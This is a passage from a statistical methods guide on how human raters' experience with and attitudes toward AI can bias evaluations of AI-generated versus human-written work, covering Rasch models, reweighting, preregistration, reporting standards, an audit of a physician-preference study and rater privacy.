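If a leaflet's quality is 1.5 logits, the rater's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2 and the difficulty of the step from 3 to 4 is 0.3, subtracting the last three from the first gives 0.5. The rater is then about 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a rater one logit stricter, the result is −0.5, and a 4 is about 0.61 times as likely as a 3.

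In a worked example by Thomas Eckes in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), eighteen raters marked essays by 307 learners of German on three criteria, with two raters for each essay. Despite their training, the strictest and most lenient raters were more than four logits apart. With a four-logit difference, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks are about 55 times greater with the more lenient rater.

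The model can separate severity from quality only if raters' work overlaps. If one group of raters scores some leaflets and another group scores the rest, a low average from one group could mean that its raters are strict or that its leaflets are poor. In Eckes's study, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, which linked all 18 raters.

#### Finding raters who are severe only towards AI work

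The basic model gives each rater a single severity, so researchers have to add a term for each combination of rater and source to find raters who treat AI work differently. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that models of this kind also usually assume that severity doesn't depend on the order in which raters see the work.

Eckes describes such a test for whether raters favour men or women, and researchers can adapt it by replacing the writer's gender with the source of the work. They first estimate the rest of the model, then hold those values fixed and estimate the rater-by-source terms. Dividing each of these terms by its standard error gives a *t* value, and Eckes treats values beyond ±2 as a sign of substantial bias. If a rater is 1.2 logits stricter towards AI leaflets than the rest of the model predicts, with a standard error of 0.4, then *t* =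 3.

Some values will pass the ±2 limit by chance. Of the 611 combinations of rater and learner that Eckes checked, 3.9% did, about what chance would produce. Of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, 18.5% did, so some raters really were stricter on some criteria than on others.

The test compares raters with one another. If everyone on the panel marks AI work down equally, the model will estimate lower quality for the AI leaflets and flag no raters. Detecting a bias shared by the whole panel requires an outside standard.

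Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had such a standard. They asked nine AI models to rate the hatefulness of social-media comments that people had already rated, and used the people's ratings to fix each comment's position on the scale. They then checked whether each AI model was stricter or more lenient about comments aimed at particular groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models were readier than expected to call comments about Muslims hateful. Without the human ratings as a reference, the analysis would have attributed much of that common shift to the comments. (The human ratings could have biases of their own, so the result shows a difference from people, not an error.)

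#### An application to AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used Rasch measurement to reanalyse 6,312 ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and AI models, on four criteria. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After adjustment for the raters, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than T5, the other models and the human-written summaries.

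Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took, so differences in severity should largely cancel out. The method may have contributed to the new ranking. They could not estimate a statistical model that included the source as a facet, so they fitted a separate one for each source, and the 19 resulting scales may not be exactly comparable. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

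Separate models also make bias harder to study, because they give each rater a new severity for each source. Adjusting for that severity removes a rater's extra harshness towards AI along with their general strictness, whether the harshness was prejudice or sound judgement. A study of raters' backgrounds should estimate and report that harshness instead of removing it.

A mixed-effects model is enough for most studies of rater background, and its results are easier to read than those of Rasch measurement because they are in points. Rasch measurement is worth the extra work when scores bunch at one end of the scale or raters use the scale differently. It doesn't reduce the number of raters needed, and a comparison of AI users with non-users should still treat each rater's extra severity towards AI work as one observation.

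### Reweighting the panel

A panel may contain a different mix of people from the population that researchers want to describe. If they know each group's gap, they can recalculate the average for another mix:

population gap = (share of users × users' gap) + (share of non-users × non-users' gap).

In the earlier example, users had no gap and non-users had a gap of −0.4, so the panel with 80% users averaged −0.08. A population split evenly between users and non-users would average 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20.

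For this calculation, the researchers need to know the true share of users in the population and define "user" as the source of that figure does. The calculation also assumes that non-users on the panel have gaps like those of non-users elsewhere, which is doubtful if they volunteered for a study about AI. If users and non-users also differ in expertise, and the population has a different share of experts than the panel, the researchers need to weight by both characteristics.

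Reweighting can't make up for a group that is almost absent. With 80 users and 20 non-users, and a standard deviation of 0.6, weighting the groups equally raises the standard error of the average gap from 0.06 to about 0.075. With 98 users and two non-users, the standard error would be about 0.21, and the two non-users' ratings would get half the weight. The Microsoft code reviewers are close to this second case, since nearly all of them used AI.

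A reweighted figure estimates how a population with a certain mix of raters would score the work. It doesn't predict what would happen if non-users started using AI, because the raters chose whether to use it. Nor does it show that the population's scores are correct.

### When experience and attitude go together

People who like AI tend to use it more, which makes the effects of attitude and experience hard to separate. If nearly every user on the panel likes AI and nearly every non-user dislikes it, only the few exceptions show the effect of experience alone. With a correlation of *r* between experience and attitude, including both in a regression multiplies the standard error of each estimated effect by about 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.8 makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, so the earlier example would need about 100 raters per group instead of 36 for the same precision.

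When a model includes both experience with AI and attitude to AI, the experience term compares users and non-users who have the same attitude. If using AI makes people like it more, and liking it leads them to rate AI work higher, holding attitude constant removes part of the effect of experience. Researchers should report the experience estimate with and without attitude in the model. If the estimate shrinks when they add attitude, they can't tell from the data whether using AI changed raters' attitudes or their attitudes led them to use AI.

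Heavy users of AI tools may score AI work differently because they recognise it, so a rater's blinding index also belongs in a secondary analysis rather than the main one.

### Searching through many moderators

A questionnaire about raters makes it easy to test one characteristic after another. With five characteristics and four scoring criteria, researchers can run 20 tests. If none of the characteristics matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result with *p* below 0.05 is

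1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Researchers can also define a "regular user" as someone who uses AI tools weekly or daily, or exclude raters who finished quickly, and each choice adds another chance of a false finding. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests reduces this risk somewhat, but with 20 tests the threshold falls to 0.25%, and detecting the same effect then requires many more raters.

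It is better to choose one main moderator and one main outcome in advance. In a *preregistration*, researchers publish these choices before collecting data, together with the planned number of raters, the rules for excluding people and the exact statistical model. They can still explore other moderators, as long as they report all of them and describe any findings as hypotheses to test in another study.

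Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered the question of whether their two groups of readers had similar preferences, and they list their departures from the plan. Butler's team did not preregister their study, but they named three combined measures as the main outcomes and treated the rest as secondary. This limits the search for effects but is harder for outsiders to check than a preregistration.

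### Leaving out one rater at a time

In a small panel, one unusual rater can create a false moderator or hide a real one. Suppose six AI users have gaps of −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and +1.8, and six non-users average −0.4. The users' average is zero, so using AI appears to remove the penalty. Without the user at +1.8, their average is −0.36, almost the same as the non-users'.

Researchers can repeat the analysis, leaving out each rater in turn, and report the range of results. If the conclusion depends on one rater, they should say so and check that rater's scores for mistakes such as a reversed scale, but they should not exclude anyone for having an unusual opinion. Rater 10 in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data was strict and tended to keep to the middle of the scale. Repeating the analysis without that rater's scores would have shown whether the two leading models stayed ahead.

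Researchers should do the same with the leaflets, because one AI leaflet whose serious flaws only experienced users notice could produce the whole difference between the groups.

### Why agreement does not rule out shared bias

Raters can agree perfectly and all be biased, for example if every rater takes 0.4 points off anything that sounds like AI. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that the scores are sound, although papers often report it as evidence that they are.

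Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox, and his data contain examples of it. The two raters who agreed most often, on 70% of the essays they shared, were both more lenient than average. Another pair, who agreed on 60%, were two of the three strictest raters on the panel. A learner whose essay went to that pair would have received two similar marks, both too low by the other raters' standards. The pair that agreed least, on 10%, consisted of one of the strictest raters and one of the most lenient.

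Agreement can also be high when the scale works badly. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, nine AI models agreed fairly well on whether comments called for violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the steps between the five possible answers were in the wrong order of difficulty, which suggests that the answers did not form a proper scale. In the OpenAI summary data, pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but we would expect frequent matches because many raters gave most summaries the top score.

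A result can be useful even when raters disagree. The general readers in the fiction experiment agreed very little, but there were enough of them to show a clear overall preference for the quality of the prompted AI text.

Removing raters who disagree with the majority can make a shared bias worse. In the earlier panel of eight non-users with a gap of −0.4 and two users with no gap, the average gap was −0.32. Excluding the two users as outliers would raise agreement but move the average to −0.40, further from the correct value of zero if the AI and human work is equally good.

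## Reporting the panel and auditing a published study

Readers can judge how a panel's background affected a result only if the study describes the panel. They can't tell from the scores alone whether the raters used AI tools every day or volunteered because they liked AI.

### What to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
| How the researchers recruited raters, what the invitation said, and how many people they invited and excluded | People who like AI may be likelier to volunteer for a study about it, and some exclusion rules remove mainly heavy AI users |
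| The number of raters, as well as the number of ratings | Thousands of ratings from three people reveal little about anyone else |
| Raters' expertise in the subject they judged, and its limits | A specialist in one subject may miss errors in another |
| AI experience and AI attitude, with the exact questions and when raters answered them | "Familiar with AI" means different things to different people, and rating the work can change later answers |
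| Conflicts of interest among raters, as well as authors | A rater may stand to lose work to AI, or may sell it |
| What raters knew about the source and the purpose of the study | Labels change scores, and even mentioning AI can make raters look for it |
| How often raters recognised the source | A study can withhold the source and still fail to hide it |
| Scores for AI and human work from each group of raters | Readers may care about a population with a different mix of people |
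| How many raters skipped each background question, and how they scored | People who skip a question may differ from those who answer it |

When a paper reports scores by group, readers can reweight the result for people unlike the panel, such as the staff of a hospital where few doctors use AI. Each group's gap needs a confidence interval, because estimates from small groups are imprecise.

A study can describe its raters in a few sentences, as *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) does. The paper tests an AI system that writes surveys of research literature. Two of its three raters were senior doctoral researchers and the third was a research scientist. None had worked on the system or belonged to the authors' laboratory. They knew AI research but, according to the paper, were not specialists in every topic and did not check every technical claim. Readers can therefore trust their scores for organisation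 more than their scores for accuracy. A sentence on how often the raters used AI for writing would also have helped, since that may affect how well they recognise AI text.

A study can check whether raters recognize AI-produced work by asking one extra question about each piece. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) asked its raters, mostly university data librarians, how satisfied they were with each plan and whether they thought a person or an AI model had written it.

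Missing answers deserve a line of their own. Beck and colleagues set a good example by also reporting how participants without attitude scores performed.

### What reporting standards ask

The main standards cover much of this list, but not raters' experience with AI or their attitude to it. In language research, the usual form is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which researchers fill in to describe a study where people judge computer-generated text. The latest version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), covers how many evaluators there were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and whether they were paid. It also includes the question "Are the evaluators in this experiment domain experts?" and covers whether any of them knew the researchers or were the researchers themselves.

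Researchers could report AI experience under the form's last question about evaluators, "What other characteristics do the evaluators have?" The instructions suggest location, education, gender and age, so a researcher who hadn't thought to ask evaluators about AI would have nothing to report. The form also tells researchers to leave excluded evaluators out of the total, so readers may not learn if a quality check removed, for example, a third of the AI users. Belz and Thomson recommend that researchers complete the form before the study begins, when they can still add questions about AI.

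*Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) provides a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. One subitem is "State the number and characteristics of team members involved in performance evaluation." Another covers whether the evaluators were "masked to the identity" of the chatbot. The item on conflicts of interest covers only a study's authors, which is enough when they do the rating themselves but not when they recruit other raters.

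The explanation that accompanies the checklist comes close to including a question about raters' attitudes. It says evaluators may have biases for or against certain models, particularly as they gain experience with machine learning or with studies of this kind. It recommends blinding as the remedy and suggests two ways to show that blinding worked, but neither involves asking raters to guess the source. One is to measure how well evaluators agree, which won't reveal a bias they all share. The other is to include answers designed to be better or worse and see how evaluators judge them. This resembles planting errors, and it tests raters' judgement rather than whether they recognised the AI.

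Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early studies of AI systems that help clinicians make decisions. It covers people who use AI in their work, so it fits rating studies less well. One item, as *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces it, asks authors to "Describe the intended users of the AI system". The developers considered adding users' trust in the system but, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, left it out because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it. That is a weak reason to leave attitude out of a rating study, where researchers can print their question and let readers judge it.

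### How often studies describe their raters

Many published studies leave out basic facts about their raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer AI-generated texts. Of these papers, 23% didn't report the number of raters, and 29% gave no demographic information about the raters. Among papers that reported the number, the median was three. Only 19% discussed the limitations of their human evaluation. These figures are generous to the papers, because even minimal information on a point counted as reporting it.

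Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found better reporting. They used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers, after checking that it agreed with a set of carefully settled human judgements about as well as people agreed with one another. Papers reported something about recruitment for 90.4% of tasks and about expertise for 86.5%, but about training for only 18.7%. In the other survey, 65% of papers did not name the recruitment platform.

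The two surveys differ partly because naming a platform is more specific than saying "we recruited students". Kunilovskaya and colleagues also searched for papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers probably describe it more fully. Many of the tasks they surveyed involved building datasets. Reporting was consistently poorer for tasks that evaluated AI models, which are the most similar to a rating study.

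Neither survey gives a figure for how many papers reported raters' experience with AI. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting raters' political orientation for tasks about social or subjective language, but they don't mention AI use.

In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer. Panels that small can't show whether experience with AI affects scores, but a sentence about each panel's experience would still help readers compare studies.

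A new checklist may not change much by itself. The main language-technology conferences introduced one in 2022 that covers human annotation, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already getting better before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. Mei and colleagues offer a more practical aid, a model paragraph that describes their own panel of five coders. (Its agreement figures differ from those elsewhere in their paper, so it is worth filling in such a paragraph from the final analysis.)

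### An audit of a study of physicians' preferences

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public. Each physician saw three questions, each with one answer by a forum doctor, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta AI, in random order and without labels. With 1 as the best rank, GPT-4 averaged 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the forum doctors 2.53. GPT-4's answer ranked above the doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%).

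| | Reported | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment | Invitations through institutions, professional networks and email lists, which physicians could pass on to colleagues | How many people received one |
| Numbers | 52 physicians, three questions each | Why there are 150 rankings instead of 156 |
| Expertise | Specialty and years in practice | Whether raters knew the subjects of their questions |
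| AI experience | AI used in 19.1% of routine practice on average | The wording of the question, and which tools raters used |
| AI attitude | Nothing | Any measure of it |
| Conflicts among raters | No payment for taking part | Whether raters had a stake in AI or knew the researchers |
| What raters knew | The invitation said the study compared physicians with AI | Nothing important |
| Recognition | Nothing | Any check |
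| Scores by group | By region and years in practice | By AI use |
| Incomplete data | Only complete surveys counted | How many people started and gave up |

The 19.1% figure is hard to interpret because it could be a share of patients, tasks or working hours. Its standard deviation is 19.6 points, which is possible only if at least one physician gave a figure above 38%. The panel therefore probably mixed people who hardly used AI with a few who relied on it. The physicians also answered the question about their AI use before they ranked anything, which reminded them that the study was about AI.

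Every physician answered the question, so the researchers could have compared heavier and lighter users. The comparison would have been rough, but still more informative than the overall average. With 25 physicians in each half, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 percentage points or more in how often the two groups preferred GPT-4 to the doctor, even under favourable assumptions.

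#### Which conclusions survive

The panel's preference for the AI answers over the forum doctors' answers is too large to be due to chance. Brooks and colleagues treat all the rankings as independent, although each physician supplied three. Even if each physician's three choices were always the same, the 95% interval for GPT-4's share of wins would run from about 67% to 90%.

Bias among the raters could have produced part of that lead. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. They also note that the AI answers were more fluent and better organised than the doctors' answers, which probably made them easy to recognise. Suppose the two kinds of answer were equally good, some choices went to the AI regardless of quality, and the rest split evenly. About 57% of all choices would have to favour the AI regardless of quality to reach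 79%, since 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79. That seems high, but the study did not measure attitudes or recognition, so it can't rule this out. Physicians who recognised the AI answers and disliked AI would have reduced the lead.

The evidence that GPT-4 was better than Meta AI is weaker. GPT-4 won 57% of those comparisons, and the interval of roughly 49% to 65% includes an even split.

The study also concludes that the preference was consistent across continents. Europe and the "Americas" category (separate from North America) had one physician each, so the agreement across regions is mostly agreement between physicians in North America, Africa and Asia. Brooks and colleagues call the regional differences descriptive. Some of the regional figures are also wrong. The abstract gives the European physician's average rank for Meta AI as 1.33, but the main text gives 1.67. For the physician from the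 Americas, the abstract gives 1.75, which can't be the average of three whole-number ranks.

The rankings also can't show that the AI answers were accurate. The paper calls them rankings of accuracy and responsiveness, but the physicians were asked which answer "most appropriately answers the question", and nobody checked the answers against a medical reference. A physician may have ranked a clear, well-formatted answer first without noticing a mistake in it.

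Finally, Brooks and colleagues see the results as a sign of "growing professional acceptance" of AI. But the physicians didn't know which answers came from AI, so their preference doesn't show that they accept it, and a single survey can't show a trend. The safest conclusion is that this group of mostly young physicians preferred two chatbots' answers to those other doctors had written on Reddit. In the Hannover study, the raters overwhelmingly preferred the doctors, but they were comparing an older model with a hospital's drug information service.

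### Two versions of a limitations paragraph

In an invented study, doctors at one hospital score leaflets about heart medication on a five-point scale, and the AI leaflets come out 0.22 points ahead. A vague limitations paragraph might read:

> Our raters may not represent all doctors, and their familiarity with AI may have influenced their scores. Future research should use larger and more diverse panels.

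This would fit almost any rating study. It doesn't tell readers whether the AI's lead is more likely to be too large or too small. A more useful version would be:

> Our panel probably overstates how well the hospital's doctors as a whole would rate the AI leaflets. Regular AI users made up 80% of our raters (48 of 60), but only 50% of doctors in the hospital's staff survey. Users scored the AI leaflets 0.30 points above the human ones, and non-users scored them 0.10 points below. Weighting the groups to match the staff survey reduces the AI's lead from 0.22 to 0.10 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.26), so the hospital's doctors may have no preference. We don't know which group judged quality better. Suspicion may also have hurt the AI leaflets more than the human ones, because raters thought AI had written 60% of the AI leaflets and 30% of the human ones. If they took 0.4 points off each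 leaflet they suspected, as similar doctors did in our label experiment, this lowered the AI leaflets' scores by about 0.12 points relative to the human ones.

The weighted lead is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.10, and the reduction due to suspicion is 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.12. The interval is based on an assumed standard deviation of half a point for individual gaps within each group. The researchers should not simply add the two adjustments together, because the first estimates what the hospital's doctors would think of the leaflets and the second estimates how good the leaflets are once suspicion is set aside.

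Researchers who did not measure raters' AI use can still report which way the bias probably runs and how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Brooks and colleagues, for example, could have written that their recruitment probably favoured the AI answers, and that about 57% of choices would have to be automatic to explain those answers' whole lead.

### Privacy in small expert panels

A detailed description can identify a rater without naming them. "A female cardiologist with more than 20 years' experience who never uses AI" may fit only one person at a hospital. If the paper also gives her scores, her colleagues can find out how she rated their leaflets.

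The physician study shows how easily this can happen. Brooks and colleagues collected no names or internet addresses and said they analysed results in aggregate to protect confidentiality. But only one physician was from Europe, so the European average is that physician's own result. If the abstract's 1.33 is right, the physician ranked Meta AI first twice and second once, because no other three ranks average 1.33. Physicians passed the invitation on to colleagues, so someone may well know who the European was.

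Researchers can avoid much of this by collecting less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for fuller reporting should not pressure researchers into gathering sensitive data they don't need. For a study of AI leaflets, raters' AI use and medical specialty probably matter more than their exact age. Broad categories, such as "weekly or more" instead of "many times a day", are often enough.

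Reporting each characteristic separately is also safer than publishing a table with one row per rater, which would show how the characteristics combine in each person. A paper can state that three of five raters were cardiologists and that four of the five used AI every week without revealing which cardiologists used it.

Leaving out the scores of a very small group may not hide them. Suppose five raters give the AI leaflets an average of 3.4, and the four regular users among them average 3.5. Readers can work out the one non-user's average as 5 × 3.4 − 4 × 3.5 = 3.0. To prevent this, the researchers would have to withhold the users' average too. Readers lose little, because a comparison of four people with one is too imprecise to support a conclusion about AI experience.

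Researchers should tell raters before the study begins which details they plan to publish, and they can let each rater check the final description. If readers need a more detailed analysis, an independent statistician can run it on the confidential data and publish only the conclusion. When even a broad description would identify someone, the researchers should state that they withheld it for privacy, so that readers don't assume they never asked raters for the information.
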